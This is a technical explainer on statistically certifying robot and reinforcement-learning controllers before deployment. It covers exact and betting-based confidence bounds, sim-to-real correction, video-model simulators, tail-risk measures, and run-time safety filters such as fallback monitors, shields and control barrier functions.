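Suppose $k$ of $n$ trials fail. The exact upper bound on the failure rate, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the rate $p_U$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would occur with probability $\delta$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} = \delta.$$

The owner approves the candidate if $p_U$ is at most 10%. With no failures, the formula reduces to $(1-p_U)^n = \delta$, and since $0.9^{29}$ is 4.7%, the candidate needs at least 29 successes in a row. The table shows what happens if the owner allows some failures, and how often a policy with a true success rate of 95% would pass.

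| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a 95% policy passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% |
| 5 | 103 | 59% |
| 11 | 179 | 81% |

The short test saves time but rejects most good candidates. At 47 seconds an episode, the 179 trials would take about two hours and 20 minutes.

The closer a policy's failure rate is to the threshold, the more trials it takes to tell which side it is on. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many trials are needed to show with 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 5%. It takes 45 trials if none fail and 2,275 if 100 fail, which is an observed failure rate of 4.4%.

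The bound assumes that trials are independent and that their conditions resemble those of normal use. In the example of the creaking parts, the policy that always pushes normally falls short of 90% in normal use, but it will probably pass if a technician supplies only good parts for the trials. The bound will then be wrong for the factory because it describes only good parts. To avoid this, someone has to draw the test parts at random from the normal supply and spread the trials over the shifts and temperatures in which the arm will work.

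### Accidents too rare to count

With no failures and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is close to $3/n$, because $\ln 20$ is about 3. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that did not occur in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. For example, a drug that harmed none of 300 patients could still harm up to 1% of those who take it.

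The rule shows why trials can't settle the question for rare accidents. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, or 20 years. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles in six years.

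The same hundred cars would need about 400 years to estimate the death rate to within 20%. The injury rate is easier to test, because there were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. About four million miles without an injury would be enough, and the fleet could drive that far in two months.

### Checking after every trial

The exact bound holds only if the number of trials is fixed in advance. An owner watching the arm will be tempted to check the bound after each episode and stop as soon as it passes. The candidate then gets several chances to pass, at the trial counts in the table above. A candidate just under 90% has a 4.7% chance of passing at the 29th trial. If it has failed once by then, it can still pass at the 46th, or with two failures at the 61st, or with three at the 76th. By the 76th trial, its total chance of having passed is 10.3%, about twice what the owner intended,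 and that chance keeps rising with more trials.

GS and colleagues suggest saving effort by adding trials only while certification still looks feasible. Their bound doesn't cover a test extended after looking at the results, although their experiments used a fixed number of episodes.

A *confidence sequence* solves this problem, because it stays valid at every stopping time. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, build one from an imaginary game. To test the claim that the success rate is $m$, a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the claim before each trial. If $y_t$ is the result, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the wealth becomes

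$$W_t(m) = W_{t-1}(m)\,\big[1+\lambda_t\,(y_t-m)\big].$$

The gambler may choose the stake $\lambda_t$ using only earlier results, and may never risk going into debt. If the true rate is $m$, the bracket averages 1, so the game is fair and no strategy makes money on average. By *Ville's inequality*, the chance of the wealth ever reaching $1/\delta$ is then at most $\delta$. For example, take $\delta = 0.05$. If more than 5% of gamblers could reach 20 and leave, the average gambler would leave with more than the 1 they started with, which is impossible in a fair game.

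For the arm, $m = 0.9$ and the gambler bets on success. With a stake of $5/9$, a success multiplies the wealth by $1 + \tfrac{5}{9}\times 0.1 = 1.056$, and a failure multiplies it by $1-\tfrac{5}{9}\times 0.9 = 0.5$. The first five trials might go like this:

| Trial | Result | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 1.056 |
| 2 | Success | 1.114 |
| 3 | Success | 1.176 |
| 4 | Failure | 0.588 |
| 5 | Success | 0.621 |

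The owner approves the candidate when the wealth reaches 20. That takes 56 successes if there are no failures, and each failure adds about 13 to the number of successes needed. A policy with a true success rate of 95% needs about 180 trials on average, and one with a rate of 97% needs about 95. If the true rate is below 90%, every bet loses money on average, so the chance of wrongly approving the policy stays below 5% however many trials the owner runs.

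A stake of $1/0.9$, the largest allowed, multiplies the wealth by $1/0.9$ at each success and reduces it to zero at the first failure. The wealth passes 20 after 29 straight successes, so this stake is equivalent to the 29-in-a-row rule. The smaller stake needs more trials to pass 20 when every trial succeeds, but it leaves some wealth after a failure.

To get a full interval, one plays the same game against every possible value of $m$ and keeps the values against which the wealth has never reached the limit. The method also works for partial scores between 0 and 1, where people often use a t-test instead. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) gives an example of eight trials from a robot with a true success rate of 55%, in which the first five happen to fail. After the second trial, the results have no spread, so the t-test gives an interval of 0% to 0%.

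### What a simulator shows by itself

Simulated trials cost almost nothing, and 100,000 of them would estimate the candidate's success rate in the simulator to within a fraction of a percentage point. The real rate may differ because of the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between how a simulator and the real environment respond to the same policy. Simulated trials cannot show how large this gap is, but if it lowers the success rate by at most five points, a simulated rate of 97% means a real rate of at least 92%. Chen and Weng describe an earlier method by Vincent and colleagues that works this way, and point out that its result is valid only if the assumed limit on the gap is correct.

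The most common response to the gap is *domain randomisation*. The designer varies friction, masses, delays and lighting at random during training, and looks for the policy with the best average performance:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J_\xi(\pi)\big],$$

where $\xi$ stands for one setting of the simulator and $p$ is the range of settings the designer chose. This resembles SOReL, which averages over models learned from a log, but here the weights come from the designer's judgment instead of data. It often produces sturdier policies. It promises nothing about the real machine, however. A policy could succeed 98% of the time at nine friction levels and 60% at a tenth, for an average of 94%, and the factory's sockets might have the tenth. They might also differ in a way that none of the simulator's parameters describes.

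CORE-RL replaces the average with a separate test for each setting. It is meant for buyers who get a policy from a vendor as a sealed program. An episode counts as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget, so a policy can't look safe by giving up early. GS and colleagues added noise to the policy's observations and actions, ran 10,000 simulated episodes at each noise level, and computed the exact binomial bound. They divided $\delta$ among the nine combinations of noise in each grid so all nine bounds hold together with 90% confidence.

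They tested 12 policies, four in each of three environments, and required a failure rate of at most 5%. Without noise, only two passed. A third failed 4.6% of the time, but they rejected it because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1%. One of the two that passed steered a simulated robot to a goal. It failed only 3% of the time with 10% noise in its actions, but 39% of the time with 5% noise in its observations.

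GS and colleagues also used Hoeffding's inequality to compute lower bounds on the average return, but these were too low to be useful. The same policy earned 21.7 on average, and its lower bound was −278. The calculation subtracts 300 from the average, which corresponds to assuming that returns can vary over a range of 20,000.

All of this happened in simulation. The certificate would also hold for a real machine if its disturbances matched one of the tested settings. GS and colleagues list a real deployment as future work.

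*Simulation-gap functions* put a number on the gap at each state, so that a designer can allow for it. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, compare a simple mathematical model $f$ with a detailed, noisy simulator $\hat f$. For each state variable $i$ they look for a function $\gamma_i$ with

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_w\,\hat f_i(x,u,w) - f_i(x,u)\,\big| \le \gamma_i(x,u),$$

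where $x$ is the state, $u$ the command and $w$ the noise. They run both systems from a grid of states, fit $\gamma_i$ to the differences, and add a margin for the states between grid points and for sampling error. The margin relies on limits on the noise and on how fast both systems change from one state to the next, which they estimate from data. Then they design a controller that works for the simple model even if every step is off by as much as $\gamma_i$.

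For a small wheeled robot, an earlier controller that ignored the simulator's noise collided with obstacles in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on its collision rate from the starting point tested is about 0.3%.

The formal guarantee of 95.95% is weaker than it sounds. It concerns the average path rather than each run, and the proof bounds the sampling error for each state and command separately, not for all of them at once. The gap is also measured between a model and a simulator, which the method assumes is close to reality. Measuring it the same way on a real robot would be infeasible, because an ordinary grid fine enough for the spacing that the paper specifies has about 13 million starting points, and the robot would have to run each of 441 possible commands 1,000 times from every point.

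### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

A small number of real trials can measure the simulator's error where it matters, in the policy's success rate. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, call their method SureSim. It has four steps:

1. Draw $n+N$ situations at random from those the robot will meet, and rebuild each of them in the simulator.
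2. Run the policy in all the simulated versions and record the scores $f_i$.
3. Pick $n$ of the situations at random and run the real robot in them too, recording the scores $Y_i$.
4. Use the pairs to correct the simulated average:

$$\hat\mu = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)}_{\text{correction}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i}_{\text{simulated average}}.$$

Suppose the arm succeeds in 97% of 1,060 simulated episodes. When 60 of those episodes are repeated on the real line, the arm succeeds in 54, compared with 58 in simulation. The correction is $-4/60$, or −6.7 points, so the estimated real success rate is 90.3%. The simulator's errors cancel on average, as the generator's do in DR-PPI. Badithela and colleagues then compute a confidence interval with the betting method, so the guarantee holds for a finite number of trials and doesn't depend on the simulator's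 quality.

The number of real trials a simulator saves depends on how well its scores correlate with real ones. Adding simulations can't make the interval narrower than the uncertainty in the correction. If real and simulated scores have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their difference is $2(1-\rho)$ times that of the real scores, so simulation helps only when $\rho$ is above 0.5.

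Badithela and colleagues tested this with a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. One policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and they measured how well it handled the other objects. With 60 paired objects and 700 extra simulated ones, the average width of the 90% interval fell from 18.7 points to 16. These are the results for all three experiments:

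| Policy and starting positions | Correlation between paired scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose policy, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General-purpose policy, three easier positions | −0.05 | None |

A saving of a quarter is modest for the work involved. Each of the 60 tomato-policy "trials" was an average over five runs of the real robot, so the robot still ran 300 times. The last row should concern the arm's owner. Over the three easier positions, the general-purpose policy succeeded more often, and the simulator couldn't predict which of the remaining attempts would fail. A policy good enough to deploy may fail mostly because of details too small for a simulator to reproduce.

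The proof also requires the real and the extra simulated situations to come from the same distribution. In the experiments, the extra objects came from an online library, which the team filtered to resemble the real objects. If the library's objects were still easier to grasp than the real ones, the paired trials would not show it, because none of them used the library.

### Using simulators to choose the bets

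Chen and Weng drop the pairing. Their simulators only help the gambler choose a stake, and only real results change the wealth. They start with a collection of simulators, each of which predicts a mean score and a variance. After every real trial, the simulators that predicted the result well gain weight. If $m_t$ and $v_t$ are the weighted mean and variance before trial $t$, the stake against the claim that the true mean is $m$ is

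$$\lambda_t(m) = \kappa\,\frac{m_t-m}{v_t+(m_t-m)^2},$$

cut off where it would risk the gambler's whole wealth. The number $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, sets how boldly to bet. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas use a similar formula with the average and variance of the real results so far, which are unreliable in the first few trials.

Bad simulators lead to bad bets, which make the wealth grow more slowly but can't make the game unfair. The proof in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026), an earlier note by Chen and Weng, uses no property of the simulators. It requires only that the real trials are independent and come from the conditions of interest.

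The size of the stake matters a great deal for a policy that rarely fails. Suppose the simulators correctly predict a 95% success rate for the arm. Against $m = 0.9$, the formula gives a stake of $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 1$, the value in the earlier note, a failure removes 90% of the wealth while a success adds only 10%, so the wealth tends to shrink and the good candidate will usually not pass. With $\kappa = 0.5$, it passes after about 182 trials on average. Even perfect simulators couldn't reduce this average much below 180, because the wealth grows fastest at the stake of $5/9$ in the worked example. Simulators help by finding a sensible stake from the start.

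Across synthetic data and tests of three physical robots, Chen and Weng's intervals were 52% narrower on average than those of other valid methods. They were 32% narrower with at most 30 trials and 10% narrower with at most ten. These figures average over nine methods, so they don't show how much simulators add to ordinary betting. For two of the robots, the simulators were probability distributions with no physics. For the third, a humanoid following movement commands, three versions of a physics simulator did about as well as much larger sets of such distributions.

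### Video models as simulators

Building a physics simulator of a cluttered table can take months, but a video model can start from a photograph. The Gemini Robotics team at Google DeepMind described such a system in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). They took Veo 2, which generates video from text, and trained it further on recordings of robots. Each policy reacted to eight seconds of generated video imitating the views from a robot's four cameras, and people judged from the video whether the policy had succeeded.

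The team compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. In the basic test, eight policies each faced 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The system ranked the policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. To score a ranking, the team used the *mean maximum rank violation*. For each policy $i$, it finds the policies $j$ that the prediction puts in the wrong order with $i$ and takes the largest real difference in success rate:

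$$\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}[\,i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}\,].$$

A perfect ranking scores 0 even if the predicted success rates are wrong, and correlation isn't much better. If two policies succeed 90% and 95% of the time, a model that predicted 45% and 47.5% would get a perfect result on both measures. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), which sets out a plan for building video models as evaluators, still uses correlation with real success rates as its central measure.

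The bias can go in either direction, so an owner can't apply a standard correction. Veo's predictions were too low, but in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both video models tested made the tasks look easier than they were. Models can overestimate success because they sometimes show a robot completing a task after it has missed the object. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports on a model trained to avoid this. Its average error in success rates was 7.1 points, compared with 12.9 for an existing model. These errors were measured against a physics simulation rather than a real robot.

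*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the highest correlation with real results, 0.983 over six policies. But its model received the recorded actions from 90 real sessions per policy and only had to predict their consequences. It didn't have to generate images good enough for the policy to react to, and a policy that has never run has no such recordings. In *PlayWorld* (2026), policies did react to generated images, and the correlation was 0.88. Part of the disagreement may be noise in the real results, because each policy's real success rate came from only 20 trials. For a policy that succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, the exact 95% interval runs from 68% to 99%.

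Video length is another limit, as it was for the models that Deng and colleagues tested. The Gemini team says that generating a consistent minute of video is an unsolved problem. Their model also sometimes made objects appear from nowhere, especially when the gripper touched something small.

Video models are better at finding failures than at bounding how often they occur. The Gemini team edited photographs to add hazards and watched what a policy did in the simulated scenes. When told to grab a red block quickly, the policy moved the gripper into a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors. The team then set up both scenes with props, and the real robot did the same. To bound the success rate, Badithela and colleagues suggest replacing the physics simulator in SureSim with a video model, whose bias would not invalidate the bound. Whether this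 reduces the number of real trials needed depends on how well the video model predicts individual episodes.

### The trials are first runs too

A certificate from real trials comes after the policy has first run, so the owner has to accept the risk of the trials without it. That risk is reasonable for the assembly line. In the plan with 179 trials, the owner can stop at the twelfth failure because the candidate can no longer pass. A candidate that succeeds only 60% of the time would reach twelve failures after about 30 trials. The owner would lose at most 12 parts, unless a single failure can break the arm.

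The same plan isn't feasible for a chiller plant, where each episode lasts a year, and on a high-current fusion device, twelve failed pulses could do damage that outweighs any benefit from the new controller. Dangerous machines also need stricter thresholds, which take more trials. Showing a success rate of 99.9% with 95% confidence takes 2,995 successes in a row, and a policy just short of that standard would fail about three times on average in that many trials.

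## What protects against a single disastrous episode?

The tests described so far mostly concern a policy's average return, so a policy can pass all of them and still wreck the machine in a single episode. Guarding against this requires a limit on how bad the worst episodes can be, and probably also a component that can overrule the policy while it runs.

### Two controllers with the same average

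Suppose an owner is choosing between two new controllers for a server room, and an episode is one day. The steady controller saves €50 of electricity every day. The risky one saves €100 every day, but on one day in 200 it wrecks a cooling unit that costs €10,000 to replace. Its expected daily saving is €100 − €10,000/200 = €50, so the two controllers have the same performance.

A 100-day trial would probably lead to the wrong choice of controller. The risky controller has a 61% chance of finishing the trial without a wreck, in which case it would look twice as good as the steady one. Over a full year, it has an 84% chance of wrecking at least one unit.

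Rare losses also loosen any bound on the average return. The risky controller's daily return ranges from −€9,900 to €100. Even with 600 days of records from the controller itself, Hoeffding's inequality would put the lower bound about €500 below the observed average, a gap ten times the expected saving.

### Limits on costs, tails and single steps

A limit on expected cost, $V_c^\pi \le \xi$, is also a limit on an average. Suppose the cost counts degree-minutes above the temperature limit, and $\xi$ is 10 per day. A controller meets this limit if it overshoots by 10 degree-minutes every day, but also if it overshoots by 2,000 on one day in 200 and never otherwise. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) rejects expected-cost limits for this reason where a single failure would be catastrophic.

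*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) looks directly at the bad episodes. At level $\alpha$, it is the average return in the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where $F^{-1}(u)$ is the $u$-quantile of the returns. A single quantile, known as *value at risk*, can miss the disaster altogether:

| Measure | Steady controller | Risky controller |
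|---|---|---|
| Expected return | €50 | €50 |
| Value at risk, 1% | €50 | €100 |
| CVaR, 5% | €50 | −€900 |
| CVaR, 1% | €50 | −€4,900 |

Wrecks make up only half of the risky controller's worst 1% of days, so the 1% quantile falls on an ordinary day and makes this controller look better than the steady one.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) distinguishes bad luck from ignorance of the environment. A method that maximises expected return in the worst plausible environment protects against ignorance. But it still averages over good and bad luck, so it would rate the two controllers equally even if the owner knew everything about the server room.

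The strictest requirement leaves no room for luck. Wachi and colleagues write it as

$$\Pr\big[\,c(s_t,a_t)\le \xi\,\big] = 1 \quad\text{for every step } t.$$

### What past data can support

The importance sampling bounds work for expected cost as well as for expected return. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, extended them to the tail. They estimate the whole distribution of the candidate's returns from the log:

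$$\hat F(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(\tau_i)\,\mathbf{1}[R(\tau_i)\le x].$$

The weighted share of recorded episodes with a return of at most $x$ estimates the cumulative distribution of returns at $x$. Chandak and colleagues compute confidence intervals for the true distribution at a few chosen values of $x$. Because a cumulative distribution never decreases, these intervals also limit it everywhere in between. Together they form a band that contains the whole true curve with probability at least $1-\delta$, so the lowest CVaR of any curve in the band is a lower bound on the true CVaR with at least the same probability.

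In tests that included a simulator of diabetes treatment, the method's bounds on the mean were often about as tight as the 2015 bound by Thomas and colleagues. The CVaR bounds needed more data. The method has the usual requirements and weaknesses of importance sampling.

Assuming a shape for the tail reduces the data needed but can lead to underestimating the danger. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) proves that its estimate of a new policy's CVaR is accurate if that policy stays close to the current one. However, the formula assumes that the tail is that of a normal distribution. For the risky controller, a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance gives a 1% CVaR of about −€1,830, while the true figure is −€4,900.

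The risk of an accident that has not yet happened is even harder to estimate. If the existing controller ran for 600 days without a wreck, the rule of three implies that it could still wreck on as many as 0.5% of days, which is the risky controller's rate. The same log is weaker evidence about a new controller.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) point out that even if an action has never led to a certain state in a very large number of records, a confidence interval can't rule out that it sometimes will. They therefore have to assume either that they know which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least a certain probability. Protection at run time also depends on this kind of knowledge about the environment.

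### A fallback controller

The *Simplex architecture* combines an untrusted controller with a trusted one and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers originally proposed it for testing new controllers on dangerous equipment, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) gives a simple switching rule:

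$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{new}} & \text{if the predicted next state is in the safe set } C,\\ u_{\text{fallback}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The safe set must contain only states from which the fallback can still prevent an accident. For example, a cart approaching a wall might be able to accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s². At speed $v$ it needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop, so a state can be in the safe set only if the cart's distance $d$ from the wall is at least $v^2/2$.

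Suppose the controller acts ten times a second, and the cart is 2.1 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s. The new policy selects full acceleration. After a tenth of a second of this, the cart would be 1.895 metres from the wall and would need 2.205 metres to stop. The monitor predicts this and brakes at once, so the cart stops 10 centimetres from the wall. A monitor that checked only the present state would allow the acceleration, because 2.1 metres is enough to stop from 2 m/s. The cart would then hit the wall at almost 0.8 m/s, even if it braked fully from the next step on.

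*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) simulates a system with the same limits and update rate. The backup trajectory crossed the safety boundary under one of the switching filters, and the article suggests adding a buffer.

If the fallback works from only a few states, the new policy has little freedom. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) gives an example in which a vehicle's intended path passes an obstacle on one side, but its fallback leads to a line on the other. Two common methods allow an action only if the vehicle could switch to the fallback immediately or almost immediately afterwards. They therefore reject many states from which it could safely continue for a while and switch later. A third method, gatekeeper, searches for a safe moment to switch and interferes less.

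Another way to gain freedom is to have several fallbacks and choose among them as conditions change, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) do in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Their system kept a mobile robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults and when the main controller was a network trained by behaviour cloning.

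All of this requires a safe fallback. PACMAN's fallback is to send no command, which is safe only where doing nothing is harmless. The monitor also has to know the state. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) reports that a widely used way of certifying such monitors violates the conditions that the safety argument depends on.

### A shield computed from the log

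A *shield* is a list of the actions allowed in each state. Galesloot and colleagues compute theirs from offline data in three steps:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities and put an interval around each. With $N$ records of an action in a state, the margin is $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta_T)/(2N)}$, where $\delta_T$ is one transition's share of the total error probability.
2. Mark the unsafe states and the target states. For each action, calculate the probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state first. The calculation assumes the least favourable probabilities within the intervals, and the safest available actions afterwards.
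3. Forbid the action if the resulting probability of failure is above a threshold $\theta$.

In symbols, with $Q$ as the probability of success,

$$Q(s,a) = \min_{T}\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

and the shield allows action $a$ if $Q(s,a) > 1-\theta$. Target states count as 1 and unsafe states as 0. With probability at least $1-\delta$ all the intervals are correct, and every allowed action then meets the threshold in the real environment, provided the safest actions follow it.

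In the earlier server-room example, the log had 100 records of the slow fan in the hot state. Suppose the servers overheated in two of them. With $\delta = 0.1$ spread over 24 possible transitions, the margin is 17.6 percentage points, so the probability of overheating could be as high as 19.6%. A shield with $\theta = 5\%$ forbids the slow fan there, although the estimate is only 2%. The shield would need about 3,400 records with the same 2% rate to allow the slow fan.

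Galesloot and colleagues combine the shield with SPIBB, which copies the baseline wherever records are scarce. They first remove forbidden actions from the baseline and divide their probability equally among the allowed ones. SPIBB then uses this corrected baseline and looks for improvements only among the allowed actions. The finished policy never takes a forbidden action, so it needs no checking at run time.

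Each experiment was run 1,000 times on four simulated tasks. In the largest, a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, the average of the worst ten shielded runs was better than the average of all the unshielded runs at every dataset size. On Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it, shielded policies trained on little data avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

An action that counts as "safe" can still carry risk up to the threshold $\theta$, which was 20% in three of the tasks and 1% in Pacman. The shield also does not account for risks already taken, so a policy could accept a new 1% risk at each of 20 steps, always with a safe way to continue, and fail in 18% of episodes. If no action meets the threshold, the method allows those that come closest, and the guarantee no longer holds.

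The performance guarantee also changes, because SPIBB now compares the new policy with the shielded baseline. If the shield has removed the old controller's most rewarding actions, the new policy can outperform the shielded baseline and still collect less reward than the old controller did.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues limit the total risk in each episode with a *violation budget*. If the budget starts at 1%, an action with a 0.4% risk leaves about 0.6% for the rest of the episode. The shield allows a choice only if the expected budget afterwards, calculated with the least favourable probabilities, is no larger than the current budget. This keeps the total probability of a violation within the original 1%.

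In experiments, a simpler shield that trusts the estimated probabilities and uses no intervals often broke the safety requirement when samples were few, while the robust shield met it. However, in one Pacman variant the smallest samples gave such wide intervals that no robust shield existed. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, so for small probabilities the theorem is better evidence than the experiment. The samples came from a simulator that could try every action in every state, whereas an ordinary factory log would have large gaps.

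### A control barrier function

Shields of this kind need a finite list of states, at least for the part of the problem that matters for safety. For positions and speeds, engineers often use a *control barrier function* $h$, which is at least zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The controller has to obey

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from danger, $h$ may fall quickly. At the boundary, where $h = 0$, it may not fall at all. A filter checks each command and makes the smallest change that satisfies the inequality.

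If the policy sets the cart's speed directly, $h$ can be the distance $d$ from the wall. The distance falls at rate $v$, so the inequality becomes $v \le \alpha d$. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the cart may drive at up to 2 m/s when it is 2 metres away and up to 0.5 m/s when it is half a metre away. Because the speed limit falls in proportion to the distance, the cart never reaches the wall.

A real cart has momentum, and the policy usually controls its acceleration $u$. Acceleration doesn't appear in the rate of change of $d$, so the filter couldn't tell which commands to change. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) warns that the simple inequality is insufficient in such cases. Subtracting the braking distance solves the problem. If $b$ is the maximum braking rate, then

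$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}, \qquad \dot h = -v - \frac{vu}{b}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u \le b\Big(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\Big).$$

For a speed of 2 m/s, with $b = 1$ m/s² and $\alpha = 1$ per second, the filter allows the following:

| Distance from the wall | $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 4 | 1 m/s² |
| 4 m | 2 | 0, so the cart may keep its speed |
| 3 m | 1 | −0.5 m/s², half braking |
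| 2 m | 0 | −1 m/s², full braking |

The switching rule would still allow full acceleration at 3 metres and then brake hard. The barrier filter intervenes earlier and more gently. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* likewise finds barrier filters slightly more conservative than switching.

The calculation is reliable only if its inputs are accurate. Suppose the cart is 2 metres from the wall and moving at 2 m/s. If the floor is wet and the brakes achieve only 0.8 m/s², the cart hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s. If the brakes work normally but the sensor overstates the distance by 30 centimetres, the cart hits the wall at nearly 0.8 m/s.

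A safety margin can cover such errors if the engineer knows how large they can be. With $\hat f$ as the model's prediction of the next state, *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses the condition

$$h\big(\hat f(x,u)\big) - c \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x).$$

Here $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and limits how much $h$ may fall per step. If the model never overestimates the next $h$ by more than $c$, the real machine stays safe. A larger $c$ covers larger errors but may leave no command that satisfies the condition.

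*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tested a barrier filter on a simulated humanoid whose controller had an inaccurate model. During sideways steps that would make the robot's feet collide, the feet overlapped by more than 3 centimetres without the filter but never touched with it.

### Training with a filter and removing it

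On a physical humanoid, noisy estimates of the robot's state make a run-time filter harder to use. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, therefore used the filter only during training in simulation. If the policy proposes a velocity $v$ that violates the inequality, the filter replaces it with

$$v_{\text{safe}} = v + \frac{-\alpha h - \nabla h \cdot v}{\lVert\nabla h\rVert^2}\,\nabla h,$$

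where $\nabla h$ is the direction in which $h$ increases fastest. This is the smallest correction that works. The reward also penalises the policy for proposing unsafe velocities, so that it learns to avoid them without help.

They first tested the idea on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. These are the success rates in 1,000 random environments:

| Training | With the filter at run time | Without it |
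|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained with the filter alone came to depend on it, and without the filter it did worse than a policy that had never had any protection. Adding the penalty largely fixed this, but removing the filter still raised the failure rate from 1% to 7.3%.

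Yang and colleagues then trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran them on the real machine without a filter. For walking, $h$ was the distance to the nearest obstacle, and for stairs it was the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser. The robot steered around obstacles even when its operator's command would have sent it into one. It also climbed steps 30 centimetres high, where it caught its feet and stumbled when running a policy trained without the method.

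The paper gives no success rates for the physical robot. The barrier inequality guarantees safety only while it is enforced, so these runs show that the policy had learned to act cautiously but don't establish a limit on how often the robot would fall.

### What a filter does to performance

A filter could keep the cart away from the wall by never letting it move, but then the cart couldn't do its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing run-time checks focus on things like collisions and staying on the road, and proposes also checking whether the vehicle can still complete its route. Oh and colleagues describe another problem, "chattering", in which a policy that doesn't know about the filter keeps proposing the same unsafe action and the filter keeps overriding it.

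An overridden policy also invalidates the performance bound, because the owner tested one policy and the machine runs another. The two behave identically until the first override. If returns lie between 0 and 1, it follows that

$$J(\text{policy with filter}) \ge J(\text{policy alone}) - \Pr[\text{at least one override in an episode}].$$

Suppose the assembly-line arm's candidate has a guaranteed success rate of 95%, and a filter overrides 1% of its decisions at random. About 18% of its 20-step episodes then contain an override, and the guarantee falls to 77%. To keep the guarantee at the owner's 90%, the filter could override at most about one decision in 390.

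It is better to treat the policy and its filter as a single candidate and bound their joint performance. This works well with a shield over a short list of actions, because the engineer can calculate the probability of each action after shielding and use it in the importance weights. A barrier filter is harder to handle this way because it turns many different proposals into the same command, exactly at the limit, and a log of continuous commands will almost never contain that exact value. Importance sampling then counts the episodes where the filter would have intervened as zeros. Real trials with the filter on avoid this problem.

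Oh and colleagues argue that filtering need not reduce performance in the long run. They treat the filter as part of the environment during training and keep it on afterwards. They prove that if the filter blocks every action that would make a later failure unavoidable, and no others, the best policy in the filtered environment performs as well as the best policy that never fails.

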